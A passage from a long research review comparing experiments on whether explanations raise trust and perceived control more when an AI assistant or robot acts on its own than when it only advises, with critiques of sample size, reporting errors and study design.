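Full messages increased the share of gaze on the chat by about 5 percentage points when the assistant recommended and 10 when it acted. According to Balaskas and colleagues, participants engaged more with the assistant's information when the information mattered more. Some of the increase must come from having more to read. The difference between the modes would be more informative if the messages were equally long in both, but the researchers don't report the lengths.

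With full messages, participants also looked at the updated cart or controls 331 milliseconds sooner after the assistant acted, after adjustment for the task. They had already seen a preview of what was about to change, so they may have known where to look. But we can't tell from a quick first look whether they read what was there or would have noticed a mistake.

The researchers expected full messages to make people switch more often between the chat and the shop's controls, as they compared what the assistant reported with what was in the cart. Full messages did not increase switching overall. When the assistant acted, switching nearly doubled with minimal messages but rose by only about half with full messages. So among participants with an acting assistant, those who had full messages switched about 30 percent less.

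Balaskas and colleagues interpret this as "streamlined verification", meaning that participants could confirm what had happened without going back and forth. Participants may also have checked less because they felt reassured. Planting mistakes could help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers leave that to future work. Without planted mistakes, the experiment can show that full messages raised trust, but not that the extra trust was justified.

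A chart of individual tasks fits either interpretation. When the assistant took actions and sent full messages, participants who looked more at the chat tended to trust the assistant more. With minimal messages, the relationship was weak or negative. People may have looked at full messages for reassurance and at minimal ones for signs of trouble, but the researchers present the chart only as descriptive.

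### Which explanation of the interaction fits

Participants with minimal messages felt about as informed when the assistant acted as when it recommended, with perceived transparency averaging 4.29 and 4.18 respectively. If lost information had caused the interaction, they should have felt less informed when it acted. Perhaps little information was lost, because the cart updated in front of them and the assistant confirmed each set of actions. Full messages raised perceived transparency by about 1.0 point for recommendations and 0.9 for actions, but they raised trust much more when the assistant acted. The transparency ratings reflect only participants' own impressions, since the questionnaire didn't test what they knew about the assistant's actions.

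If the delegation argument is right, the gap between advice and action should be small when actions are easy to reverse. In this shop, participants could undo everything and paid nothing, yet the gap was large. People may want an explanation of what a system does for them even when they can undo it. But every acting task was equally reversible, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the gap would grow if an action were final. Balaskas and colleagues write that acting increased participants' sense of accountability, but none of their reported ratings measured it.

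The most important uncertainty comes from combining a preview with reasons. When the assistant only made recommendations, the preview listed steps that the participant, not the assistant, would carry out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reasons raise trust by 0.50 points whether the assistant recommends or acts, while a preview raises it by 0.05 for recommendations and 1.00 for actions. Full messages would then add 0.55 points when the assistant recommends and 1.50 when it acts, almost exactly what the researchers found. Yet the whole interaction would come from the preview, since reasons would matter equally in both cases. The experiment supports the claim that this package of information matters more when an assistant acts, but it can't show whether the same is true of explanations in the strict sense.

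### Averages above the top of the scale

According to both the methods section and the appendix, participants answered on scales from 1 to 5, so no average can be higher than 5. But the reported averages include 5.176 for perceived transparency in the group with full messages and 5.12 for trust in the acting assistant with full messages.

These are not misprints. The averages for the two modes, 5.19 and 5.16, agree with the overall figure for perceived transparency. Adding the trust coefficients to the baseline average of 3.97 also gives 5.14. A mistake in reversing negatively worded statements could inflate some scores, but neither perceived transparency statement needed reversing.

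What the error does to the result depends on where it lies:

- If everyone answered on a scale with six or seven points, and the researchers described it wrongly, the differences in points stand. They are less impressive relative to the scale, though. A gain of 1.513 covers 38 percent of the distance from 1 to 5 but only 25 percent of the distance from 1 to 7. On a seven-point scale, participants would also have had plenty of room to report more control over recommendations, which would make the lack of an effect there more convincing.
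- If only the group with full messages answered on a longer scale, comparisons between the groups are invalid, including the +0.552 and the +1.513. All the impossible averages come from that group, so this is worth considering, although its higher ratings would also explain why only its averages exceed 5. The change of sign would survive, because each group compared both modes on its own questionnaire.
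- If the scale did have five points and only the trust average for the acting assistant with full messages is wrong, the highest value it could have is 5.00. The interaction could then be at most (5.00 − 3.61) − (4.52 − 3.97) = 0.84, and it could be much smaller.
- If the error arose when the researchers processed the data, it could affect any of the ratings, and the interaction might not be real.

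The raw data would probably settle the matter. The researchers have not published them, citing participants' privacy, but offer them on request.

The effect on trust is also unusually large compared with other research. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely ratings are spread. In the shopping experiment, the difference was about 1.1 standard deviations when the assistant recommended and 3.1 when it acted. If ratings followed a bell curve, the difference when it acted would mean that a randomly chosen task with full messages got a higher trust rating than one with minimal messages about 98% of the time.

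The comparison is rough because Atf and Lewis focused on AI that does not generate content and pooled very different kinds of study. A tightly controlled experiment may also find larger effects than a survey. Still, a few extra lines of text rarely separate two groups so completely, and the impossible averages make the reported difference harder to trust.

Other details fit together poorly:

- The abstract lists unease among the things that full messages "enhanced", which would normally mean that it increased. The results, tables and discussion all report a decrease, so this is probably a wording error with no effect on the findings.
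- Participants spent about 15 seconds looking at the chat in recommending tasks with minimal messages, or 9 percent of the average task. The share of gaze reported for the same tasks is 27.8 percent. For both to be right, the tracker would have to count only about 55 seconds of gaze in a task of 177 seconds, even though the researchers required valid data for at least 70 percent of a task in two of each participant's three tasks. They may have used a narrower definition of gaze time than the one they give.
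- The three tasks took a little over eight minutes on average, and the questionnaires contained at least 56 rating items. Participants also calibrated the eye tracker and practised, all in a session that the researchers put at 10 to 12 minutes. That figure may cover only part of the visit.

The wording error is harmless, and the other two may have innocent explanations. But together with the impossible averages, they are a reason to treat the direction of the trust result as promising and its exact size as unknown.

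### The four people who failed the check

Excluding people who fail a manipulation check can bias an experiment when the treatment affects who fails, as Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) show in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. In the shopping experiment, some people in the group with full messages might have failed because they paid no attention to the reasons. Excluding them would leave a group that was unusually receptive to explanation. The group with minimal messages had no reasons to ignore, so it would not be filtered in the same way. Equal failure rates would not solve this, because different kinds of people could fail in each group.

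The bias can go in either direction. When Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on attitudes to nuclear weapons with 2,733 participants and kept those who failed the check, the original finding became stronger. They recommend putting such checks before the treatment, so that the treatment cannot affect who passes.

Balaskas and colleagues don't say which group the four excluded people came from. In a deliberately unfavourable case, all four would have received full messages and rated their trust in the acting assistant three points below their group's average, while giving the recommending assistant typical ratings. Restoring them would then lower the group's average for the acting assistant by 0.3 points and reduce the interaction from 0.96 to about 0.66. The exclusions might therefore exaggerate the effect, but they are unlikely to have created it.

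The researchers also say they preregistered their exclusion rules and main tests, meaning they set them in advance. They don't link to the registration, so readers can't compare the plan with the published analysis.

### Real explanations and real money

The assistant's messages followed fixed templates and its actions were planned in advance, so the messages were short, relevant and consistent with what happened in the cart. A working assistant has to produce explanations for whatever the user asks, and they can be confusing. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), a usability study of a conversational product advisor, found that the most severe problem was the explanation of why products appeared in a certain order. The advisor also labelled AI-written content and repeated back the requirements it had inferred, but these measures were not enough to make it understandable. A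 system that acts but explains itself poorly might get none of the benefit that the templates produced.

The mock shop also left out payment, the step that may concern people most. In a University of St.Gallen survey, just over one in five respondents trusted digital assistants to search for, filter and compare products reliably, but only 5 percent trusted an AI agent to carry out the whole shopping process. Balaskas and colleagues restrict their conclusions to short, low-stakes shopping tasks with visible and reversible outcomes, and they suggest that irreversible actions may need explicit confirmation.

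Repeated use could also change the result. People may find a preview reassuring at first but may stop reading previews after they have seen a hundred. Each participant in this experiment completed only three tasks, at most two of which could be in the acting mode.

No correction or independent replication appears to have come out by early October 2026. The record for *When Interfaces "Act for You"* in the repository of Liverpool John Moores University, where one of the researchers works, has the same abstract, including the wording about unease, and no correction notice. *The Dynamic Verifiable Multi-Agent Human Agentic Loyalty Loop (DVM-HALL) Model* (2026) proposes a related shopping experiment that would vary explanation and the mode of delegation and measure trust and overrides. The experiment would also vary how familiar the brand is and how well the seller's software works with the agent,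 and its main test concerns which brand people choose. To serve as a replication, it would need enough participants to test the interaction between explanation and delegation as well.

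## Factorial experiments that found no interaction or a different one

In another experiment, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, varied both an AI agent's autonomy and its explanations and found no interaction on trust. The 72 participants worked with two simulated firefighting agents, one of which kept far more decisions for itself. They gave the more autonomous agent lower ratings for moral trust, and extra explanation did not detectably change the gap. By contrast, Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, found that explanation had a larger effect on blame when a robot was more autonomous.

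### Sharing decisions with a firefighting agent

Participants worked through two simulated building fires on a laptop, each lasting up to 15 minutes. An agent called Brutus or Titus searched 14 offices, put out fires and rescued victims while the participant supervised it using buttons and a message window. Verhagen and colleagues modelled the task on how the Rotterdam Fire Brigade works with its firefighting robot.

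Four kinds of decision came up during a fire:

- whether to go on searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire
- whether to put out a fire or evacuate first, when the agent found a mildly injured victim in a burning office
- whether to send in human firefighters to find the source of the fire
- whether to send them in for a critically injured victim

Each time, the agent either made the choice itself or passed it to the participant. Each participant worked with both agents, one per fire, and received one of three kinds of explanation throughout. This is a mixed design, because autonomy varied within each participant and the kind of explanation varied between participants.

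Participants could always take a decision back from the agent or hand one over to it, so they had the same power to respond to both agents. Only the agent's default share of the decisions changed. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of the machine's power than one in which the person's options shrink as the machine's grow. But both agents moved around the building and acted on their own, and they went ahead with the decisions they kept unless the participant stepped in, so the experiment did not test an advice-only system.

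### How moral sensitivity settled who chose

The agents divided the decisions according to their moral sensitivity, meaning roughly how much was at stake for people's welfare, rights and values. To let the agents predict it, the researchers asked 54 people to rate descriptions of firefighting situations from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely sensitive). They then fitted a formula to the ratings for each of the four kinds of decision. This is the formula for sending firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim:

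sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes until the building could collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold − 0.48 if the victim is close to the fire's source

Suppose the temperature is above the threshold, the victim is far from the source and the building could collapse in 45 minutes. The predicted sensitivity is 6.47 − 2.25 = 4.22. The less autonomous agent handed the participant every decision that scored above 3.5, so it would hand over this one. The more autonomous agent handed over only those above 5.0, so it would make this decision itself.

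| Situation | Predicted sensitivity | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put out the fire or evacuate first: one victim, smoke spreading at normal speed, source found | 2.10 | Agent decides | Agent decides |
| Send in firefighters: hot, victim far from the source, 45 minutes left | 4.22 | Participant decides | Agent decides |
| The same rescue with 20 minutes left | 5.47 | Participant decides | Participant decides |

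The thresholds also came from the survey. Respondents had rated how comfortable they would be if the agent made each decision, and on average their comfort turned to discomfort at a sensitivity of 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues treated 4.2 as the appropriate point for handing decisions to a person and set the two agents' thresholds roughly equal distances above and below it. The less autonomous agent gave participants 70.62 percent of the decisions, and the more autonomous agent gave them 18.58 percent.

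### Three versions of the message

An agent sent a message whenever it allocated a decision. The simplest version described the situation and the options, named who would decide, and gave the predicted moral sensitivity. A second version added a chart of how much each feature, such as the temperature or the time left, had contributed to that prediction. A third replaced the chart with the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

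The chart explains the allocation by showing why the agent did or didn't rate a decision as sensitive enough to pass on to the supervisor. The list of consequences comes closer to explaining the decision itself, but it covers both options and doesn't argue for the agent's choice. A shopping assistant that explains how its product meets the buyer's requirements is justifying what it did, whereas a firefighting agent that lists what could go wrong with either option may prompt the supervisor to reconsider.

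The researchers expected this. Before the experiment, they registered the prediction that moral trust in the more autonomous agent, which kept most of the decisions, would be highest with the plainest message and lowest with the one that fully described the consequences. This prediction resembles the argument that explanations can reveal reasons to disagree.

### No detectable interaction on trust or control

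Participants rated each agent from 0 to 7 on sixteen words, such as "competent" and "ethical". Half the words measured capacity trust (whether the agent can do the job), and half measured moral trust (whether it is sincere and principled). The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect.

| Outcome | Autonomy | Explanation | Interaction |
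|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | No clear effect (p = 0.34) | No clear effect (p = 0.25) | p = 0.98 |
| Moral trust | Higher for the less autonomous agent (p < 0.005) | No clear effect (p = 0.26) | p = 0.92 |
| Stated agreement with the allocations | Higher for the less autonomous agent (p < 0.01) | No clear effect | p = 0.41 |
| Share of allocations left unchanged | Higher for the less autonomous agent (p < 0.0001) | Lower with consequences (p < 0.05) | p = 0.22 |
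| Meaningful human control | Higher for the less autonomous agent (p < 0.05) | No clear effect (p = 0.17) | p = 0.96 |

Autonomy had a modest effect on the ratings. Moral trust averaged 5.81 for the less autonomous agent and 5.44 for the more autonomous one, and capacity trust averaged 5.92 and 5.65. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that capacity trust depended mainly on how the agents behaved, and both agents searched the offices and followed firefighting guidelines in the same way.

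A p-value of 0.98 means that the differences between the groups were even smaller than chance alone would usually produce, not that there is a 98 percent chance of no interaction. A real interaction could still exist, and the paper gives no confidence intervals to show how large it might be. The tests used the rank order of the scores, so the results don't depend on every step on a rating scale being equally large.

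Meaningful human control refers to whether people stay in control of an autonomous system and morally responsible for what it does. The researchers measured five components: experienced control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the agent, appropriate interventions and a sense of moral responsibility. They converted each to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the lowest as the participant's score. The average score was 0.51 with the less autonomous agent and 0.47 with the more autonomous one.

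Because the overall score is the lowest component score, improving any other component doesn't change it. If a participant scores 0.45 for understanding the agent, 0.60 for moral responsibility and higher on everything else, an explanation that raises moral responsibility to 0.90 leaves the overall score at 0.45. Understanding the agent was the lowest component most often, in about 39 percent of cases. Several of its questions asked which victim the agent had found in which office, which a list of consequences would not help anyone remember.

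None of the five components is the same as perceived control, either. The statements about experienced control are mostly about time pressure, keeping an overview and discomfort with one's own decisions, so a participant who felt firmly in charge during a hectic fire could still score badly on them. The null result for meaningful human control is therefore weak evidence against the gain in perceived control reported in the shopping experiment.

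### Taking decisions back

Participants who saw the possible consequences left fewer allocations unchanged than either of the other groups, mainly because they took more decisions back from the agents. The chart of contributing features did not detectably change what participants did compared with the plainest message.

With the firefighting agents, the list of consequences changed behaviour but left trust roughly the same, so an experimenter who measured only trust would have concluded that the list had no effect. The shopping experiment found the opposite, with fuller messages raising trust but leaving overrides almost unchanged.

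People may have taken over more often without thinking worse of the agents. In interviews with 22 of the participants, some who had seen consequences or the chart said they took over because a human should control or answer for such a decision. Nobody who had seen only the plainest message gave that reason. The groups are too small to compare reliably, but the answers fit Verhagen and colleagues' interpretation that the consequences reminded people of their own responsibility.

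The effect was modest. When the researchers pooled all the allocations and sorted them by what participants did, the association with explanation was highly significant (p < 0.0001) but weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. Combined with the reported chi-square statistic of 27.90, that implies about 1,900 allocations, or some 26 per person. The pooled test treats the allocations as independent, although one person who dislikes delegating can contribute many takeovers, so it overstates the certainty of the result. The test in the table used one score per person for each agent and also found the effect, but with a larger p-value.

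Verhagen and colleagues also report that the effect grew with moral sensitivity when people worked with the more autonomous agent. In a chart of takeover rates, the group that saw consequences took back more decisions once sensitivity passed 4.1, while the other two groups' rates stayed flat. The researchers didn't test this pattern, although it looks like the interaction the theory predicts, with explanation mattering more when the agent has more power. The formal test of an interaction on unchanged allocations was not significant (p = 0.22).

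The design also rules out comparing the two agents at the sensitivity levels where takeovers rise. The less autonomous agent passed every decision above 3.5 to participants, so they had none of those to take back. The rise could come entirely from sensitivity, with people taking back highly sensitive decisions from any agent that keeps them. Each point in the chart also represents only 25 decisions on average, so one more takeover moves it by about 4 percentage points. Participants could return highly sensitive decisions to the less autonomous agent, so the researchers could compare the agents at that level by counting who ended up making each decision.

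Even with the explanations, participants did not intervene in most of the grave decisions. With the more autonomous agent, they intervened in only 27 percent of the allocations in the range where a human should have decided, according to the comfort survey. The standard deviation was 30 percentage points, so participants varied widely.

### Why the interaction might not have appeared

The plainest message already contained much of what a supervisor needs. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, argues that a robot should tell its human teammate which tasks each is responsible for and how autonomously it is currently operating. Every group learned from each message who would decide. Separately, the agents explained their behaviour and decisions to all three groups, for example by reporting that they were moving to an office to look for victims.

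The experiment therefore compared some explanation with more explanation. If a status report and a basic reason provide most of the benefit when a system acts, all three groups would have received that benefit, and the interaction would not appear. Verhagen and colleagues similarly suggest that there was no effect on trust because further explanations add little once an agent is transparent at a basic level. The shopping assistant's minimal messages gave no reasons, so its full messages had more to add.

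After both fires, only 38 of the 72 participants (52.78 percent) reported a difference between the agents, even though one kept 29 percent of the decisions and the other 81 percent. Of these participants, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference.

If explanation matters more only for people who realize that an agent has more power, the other 34 participants would have diluted the effect. An interaction of one point among those who noticed would average 0.53 points across all participants. Dilution can't be the full explanation, because autonomy did change moral trust and agreement in the full sample. People can react to being left out of decisions without being able to say later what was different. Still, any effect that depends on conscious comparison would be diluted.

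The range of autonomy also matters. Recommending a product is a different kind of act from putting it in the cart, whereas both firefighting agents decided some things and left others to the participant. The researchers expect that thresholds further apart would have produced larger effects of autonomy. Adding an agent that recommended a choice every time but never made one would also have brought the experiment closer to comparing advice with action.

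Finally, participants rescued between 82 and 100 percent of the victims, and most rescued all of them. Someone who watches an agent do its work competently has little need for explanations to trust it. Explanations might have mattered more after a fatal mistake, when a supervisor has to decide whether to let the agent continue.

### How many people an interaction takes

The small sample is the easiest of these explanations to check by calculation. The basic experiment has four conditions, with a separate group of n people in each. If the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of σ, the average of each group has a variance (the square of its standard error) of σ²/n.

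To find the main effect of explanation, the researcher averages the two explained groups, averages the two unexplained groups, and subtracts. Each of the four group averages enters with a weight of plus or minus one half. Weights count squared towards the variance, so:

variance of the main effect = 4 × (½)² × σ²/n = σ²/n

In the interaction, each group average enters with a weight of plus or minus one:

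variance of the interaction = 4 × 1² × σ²/n = 4σ²/n

The interaction's standard error is 2σ/√n, twice the main effect's σ/√n. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. An experiment that needs 72 people to detect a main effect would need 288 to detect an interaction of the same size equally well.

Interactions are often smaller than main effects, which quickly increases the number of people needed to detect them. Suppose an explanation raises trust by 0.3 points for advice and 0.6 points for action. The main effect is their average, 0.45, and the interaction is their difference, 0.3. The main effect is 1.5 times the interaction, so the researcher needs 4 × 1.5² = 9 times as many people to detect the interaction as to detect the main effect.

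In a mixed design, the figure of four no longer applies to every comparison. When each person rates both agents, someone who gives high marks to everything does so twice, and subtracting one rating from the other removes that habit. The more closely the two ratings go together, the more precise the difference becomes. Let r be the correlation between them, N the total number of people, and suppose there are two equally large explanation groups. If the ratings of both agents have the same standard deviation, the variances are:

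| Effect | Variance |
|---|---|
| Autonomy (within people) | 2σ²(1 − r)/N |
| Explanation (between people) | 2σ²(1 + r)/N |
| Interaction | 8σ²(1 − r)/N |

Detecting the interaction still takes four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect of autonomy, because both are estimated from the differences between each person's two ratings. It takes 4(1 − r)/(1 + r) times as many people as detecting an equally large effect of explanation, where r is the correlation between the two ratings. That is four times as many if the ratings are uncorrelated, 1.33 times as many if r is 0.5, and the same number if r is 0.6. At higher correlations, the interaction is easier to detect than an equally large effect of explanation.

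The firefighting experiment had three explanation groups, presumably of 24 people each, so comparing two kinds of explanation uses only 48 of the 72 participants, while estimating the effect of autonomy uses all of them. This raises the required sample from four times the original size to six. Detecting an interaction as large as the 0.37-point effect of autonomy on moral trust, with the same reliability, would have taken about 432 people.

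With 72 participants, the study had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction between two kinds of explanation and autonomy only if the effect on moral trust was about 0.9 points or more on the scale from 0 to 7. This estimate uses the ratings' standard deviations, 0.86 for the less autonomous agent and 1.22 for the other, and assumes that each participant's two ratings correlated at 0.5, which roughly reproduces the reported strength of the autonomy effect. The standard error for the interaction would then be 0.31 points, and an effect must be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80 percent of the time at the usual 5 percent level. The estimate is only approximate because the paper's overall test covers three groups at once and uses ranks.

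With only 72 people, Verhagen and colleagues could easily have missed an interaction of half a point. But the interaction in the shopping experiment was 0.96 points on what the researchers described as a scale from 1 to 5, which is 24 percent of the range. The same share of a scale from 0 to 7 would be 1.7 points, and even if the shopping questionnaire really ran from 1 to 7, the equivalent would be 1.1. An effect that large would probably have shown up among 72 people, so its absence must have another cause. The most convincing candidate is the richer baseline, which gave everyone in the experiment an explanation.

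### Blame for a robot's behaviour

People also blame each other when robots behave oddly. Observers in one hospital saw nurses blame co-workers for disturbing an autonomous delivery robot. A robot's explanation might prevent such suspicions, whether or not it makes anyone trust the robot.

Kim and Hinds varied both a robot's autonomy and whether it explained its behaviour, and measured how people assigned credit and blame. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) report in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* that people gave the more autonomous robot more credit or blame for the outcome, even when its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the task. Explanation led people to blame the other participants less but did not reduce the blame on the robot. Explanation reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

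That last result is an interaction between autonomy and explanation, in the direction the theory predicts. Explanations may plausibly help more when nobody appears to be steering because there is more to clear up. If a delivery robot stops in a corridor on its own, a nurse may suspect that a colleague unplugged something, and a message that the lift is full removes that suspicion. If the colleague was steering the robot, she did make it stop, so the message can't clear her in the same way.

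Lyons drew a much broader conclusion from Kim and Hinds's result, that transparency will become more important as systems become more autonomous. He also described the interaction as including greater blame of the robot, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that explanation had its larger effect in decreasing blame. Either way, an effect on who gets blamed doesn't establish a similar effect on trust or perceived control. For example, an explanation may lead a nurse to stop suspecting her colleagues, but she may still prefer to carry the supplies herself.

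Blame also depends on more than autonomy. In their own experiment, Kawai and colleagues had 48 people play a game for money against a human, a robot and a computer, and made sure they won less than they had been told to expect. The more participants saw the robot as able to plan and act, the less they named it as the cause of the poor result. A robot that seems capable may be blamed less when the cause is unclear, whereas the more autonomous robot in the earlier experiment was blamed more. Changes in blame therefore don't reliably show how much people trust a robot.

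Kim and Hinds also defined transparency more narrowly than many later experiments did. Alonso and de la Puente quote the definition as "the robot offering explanations of its actions", which leaves out previews and uncertainty. Kim and Hinds's experiment therefore comes closer to testing explanation in the strict sense than the shopping experiment, which presented reasons together with a preview. But Lyons urges caution about brief studies with novices, because people who understand a robot well may see it and rely on it quite differently. The same caution applies to an hour with Brutus and Titus.

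### Experiments that come close to varying autonomy

Some experiments combine explanation with a factor that only resembles autonomy. *In AI We Trust?* (Liu, 2021) studied 491 people and compared AI systems that follow human-written rules with systems that learn their rules from data. The source of a system's rules is separate from its power to act. A travel assistant can learn from millions of bookings which flights people like and still leave every purchase to the traveller, and a program with three handwritten rules can buy tickets on its own. Liu's comparison could show whether explanation matters more for systems that learn their rules, but not whether it matters more for systems that act.

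In the third study of *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), researchers varied whether an AI system could be explained and tried to vary how autonomous it seemed. Participants read short descriptions of harm involving AI systems and judged how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved. The attempt to change perceived autonomy did not work as intended, so the researchers dropped that factor from the analysis. They again found that explainability affected blame, but they could not test whether its effect depended on autonomy.

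They point out that perceived autonomy may still influence blame, since the manipulation failed. The failure does show how hard autonomy can be to convey in a written description. Verhagen and colleagues had a related problem. Nearly half of their participants reported no difference between the agents, even though they had worked with them directly. Researchers who cross the two factors again could ask participants after each task who made the decisions, and could run a pilot study to make sure that people notice the change in autonomy.

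## Experiments that vary only explanation or only autonomy

Several other experiments varied only explanation or only autonomy, so none of them can test whether the two interact. If we compared the effect of explaining advice in one experiment with the effect of explaining actions in another, any difference could come from the experiments' different tasks, questionnaires or participants rather than from autonomy.

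Converting both effects to standard deviations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose explanation raises trust by 0.4 points in two experiments. The participants in one are students who answer much alike, so their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. The participants in the other are a mixed public, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0. The effects are then 0.8 and 0.4 standard deviations, so explanation looks twice as effective among the students even though it added the same number of points.

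These experiments are more useful for testing single steps in the arguments, such as whether reasons make people feel more in charge of a decision or whether responsibility shifts to a system that only gives advice.

### Detailed reasons and ownership of a decision

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) asked 557 business students to make ten workplace decisions, such as whom to hire or which supplier to choose. An AI system recommended an option for each decision. 278 of the students saw the recommendation with six to eight bullet points of reasons, and the other 279 saw the same recommendation as a brief statement.

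After each decision, the students rated seven statements from 1 to 5, including whether the decision would feel like theirs, whether they would have control over the outcome and whether they would be personally responsible for the consequences. The researchers call the average rating "perceived autonomy", meaning the student's autonomy, not the machine's. This measure is close to perceived control but also covers responsibility and personal values.

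Students who saw detailed reasons scored 3.73 for ownership, against 3.84 for those who saw a brief recommendation, a difference of −0.19 standard deviations. A randomly chosen student from the brief group would report more ownership than one from the detailed group about 55 percent of the time. The paper doesn't report a test of this overall difference, but its standard deviations imply a 95 percent interval of about −0.2 to just below zero for the difference in scores. The researchers tested six of the ten scenarios. Ownership was lower with detailed reasons in all six, and the difference was significant in two.

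They suggest three reasons for the loss. Detailed reasons may make it harder to depart from the recommendation, may make the student feel like they are signing off on finished work, or may demand too much mental effort. The experiment measured none of these. Effort is the least convincing explanation, since the loss was slightly smaller for complex decisions (0.090 points) than for routine ones (0.105). That result does not support the cognitive-load model that Margondai and Mouloua tested in simulation.

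The effect also varied with personality. The differences in this table come from unrounded averages.

| Students | Brief recommendation | Detailed reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High openness to experience | 3.89 | 3.95 | +0.06 |
| Low openness to experience | 3.80 | 3.64 | −0.17 |
| High extraversion | 3.91 | 3.70 | −0.20 |
| Low extraversion | 3.77 | 3.75 | −0.03 |

Margondai and colleagues call the result for openness a complete reversal, in which intellectually curious students benefit from reasons that constrain others. The curious students' gain was 0.06 points, with a margin of error of about ±0.17, so they may not have benefited. The difference between students high and low in openness is better supported, at 0.23 points with a margin of about ±0.20. But the researchers examined five personality traits, and chance alone would produce at least one difference this large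 about one time in seven. The difference for extraversion, 0.17 points with a margin of ±0.19, could easily be due to chance.

Their other comparisons are weaker. They report that men lost twice as much ownership as women (0.137 against 0.063), and that only the men's loss was significant. The gap between the sexes is 0.074 with a margin of about ±0.19, so there is no good evidence that men and women reacted differently. They also report that the effect disappeared by the ages of 23 to 25, but among the 35 students aged 26 or over it was 0.142, more than in any younger group.

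At the end of the session, the two groups rated their autonomy in working with AI almost identically (3.38 and 3.37). The loss applied only to the decisions they made during the session, which were hypothetical. The shopping experiment also found no clear effect on perceived control over recommendations, so explaining advice seems to change people's sense of control very little.

### Two paths from an explanation to a mistake

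A sense of ownership may matter less than whether people follow bad advice. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, June 2026) reports an online experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. After each judgement, participants received an AI recommendation and could change their answer. For 102 of them, the recommendation came with a breakdown of how much certain features of the car had contributed to it.

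The AI model was originally right about 98 percent of the cars in a test. For the experiment, the researchers altered some of its input so that it would be right only half the time, and they didn't tell participants how well anyone was doing.

The most important outcome is the harmful switch, in which a participant starts with the right answer and abandons it for the AI's wrong one. Over the twelve cars, participants made an average of 0.995 harmful switches and 0.600 switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so following this AI made their answers less accurate overall.

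Suppose the AI values a car above $15,000 mainly because of its low mileage. A participant who sees this may realize that the AI has ignored the car's age, or may be impressed that it considers mileage and conclude that pricing cars is its job. The researchers found a pattern that fits both reactions. Their statistical model starts from perceived transparency, meaning how clearly participants felt they could see the AI's reasoning, and splits its association with harmful switches into separate paths.

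| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Calculation | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

The coefficients appear to be in standard deviations. On the trust path, people who rated transparency one standard deviation higher rated the AI's competence about 0.8 standard deviations higher, and each standard deviation of trust went with 0.265 standard deviations more harmful switches. The path through responsibility also links higher transparency ratings to more harmful switches. On the direct path, among people who trusted the AI equally and assigned it equal responsibility, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer harmful switches. The two indirect paths together outweigh the direct one, so people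 who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches overall.

But the researchers randomized only whether participants saw explanations. They measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the twelve cars. Participants who had repeatedly deferred to the AI might have described it afterwards as competent and responsible to justify switching, in which case the switching came before the trust. Trust and perceived transparency were also closely correlated (0.774), which makes their separate contributions hard to estimate.

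In the randomized comparison, seeing explanations correlated with harmful switches at 0.105, or about 0.3 more harmful switches per person over twelve cars. With 200 people, a difference that large would arise by chance about 14 percent of the time. The correlation with trust was 0.097, or about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and could also be due to chance. Matschak and colleagues have better evidence that feeling informed is associated with following bad advice than that explanations cause people to follow it.

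The path through responsibility still matters for the delegation argument, which assumes that people hand over responsibility along with a task. In this experiment the AI only made recommendations, and participants who assigned it more responsibility made more harmful switches. The researchers didn't test systems that act, but they conjecture that the problem will be worse with them, because explanations could make delegation look justified and lead people to monitor less. They recommend telling users about intermediate steps and letting them intervene before anything consequential happens. Harmful switches would be hard to measure in such systems, because a user who hands over the whole task makes no initial judgement to abandon.

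### A robot that leaves the planned route

The experiments on explaining actions are older, and they used scripted behaviour instead of current AI models. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people, mostly university students, accompanied a four-legged robot on a military mission through a virtual landscape. The robot chose the route to a spot where a helicopter would drop supplies, while the participant followed close behind and counted barrels that might be bombs.

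All participants watched a video of the planned route, which crossed a river by a bridge, and then followed the robot along it in a training mission. In the main mission, the robot left the route. It did so silently for half the participants, while for the other half it had been giving spoken updates from the start and, as it turned, announced a faster route "because the river had dried up".

The researchers varied both the explanation and the outcome of the mission. Half the participants in each group arrived two minutes early. The rest found quicksand in the riverbed and missed the helicopter. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at four points during each mission.

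| When participants rated the robot | Advantage of the robot that gave updates |
|---|---|
| During the training mission | No significant difference |
| Before it left the route | No significant difference |
| Just after it left the route | 1.2 points |
| Shortly before the outcome | 1.0 points |
| After the outcome | 0.8 points |

The robot acted on its own throughout, but the updates had no detectable effect on trust until it did something unexpected. Kox and colleagues suggest that participants already knew from the demonstration what the robot would do, so updates along the planned route added nothing. If they are right, explanation is valuable when an action surprises people, and autonomy matters because it makes surprises more likely.

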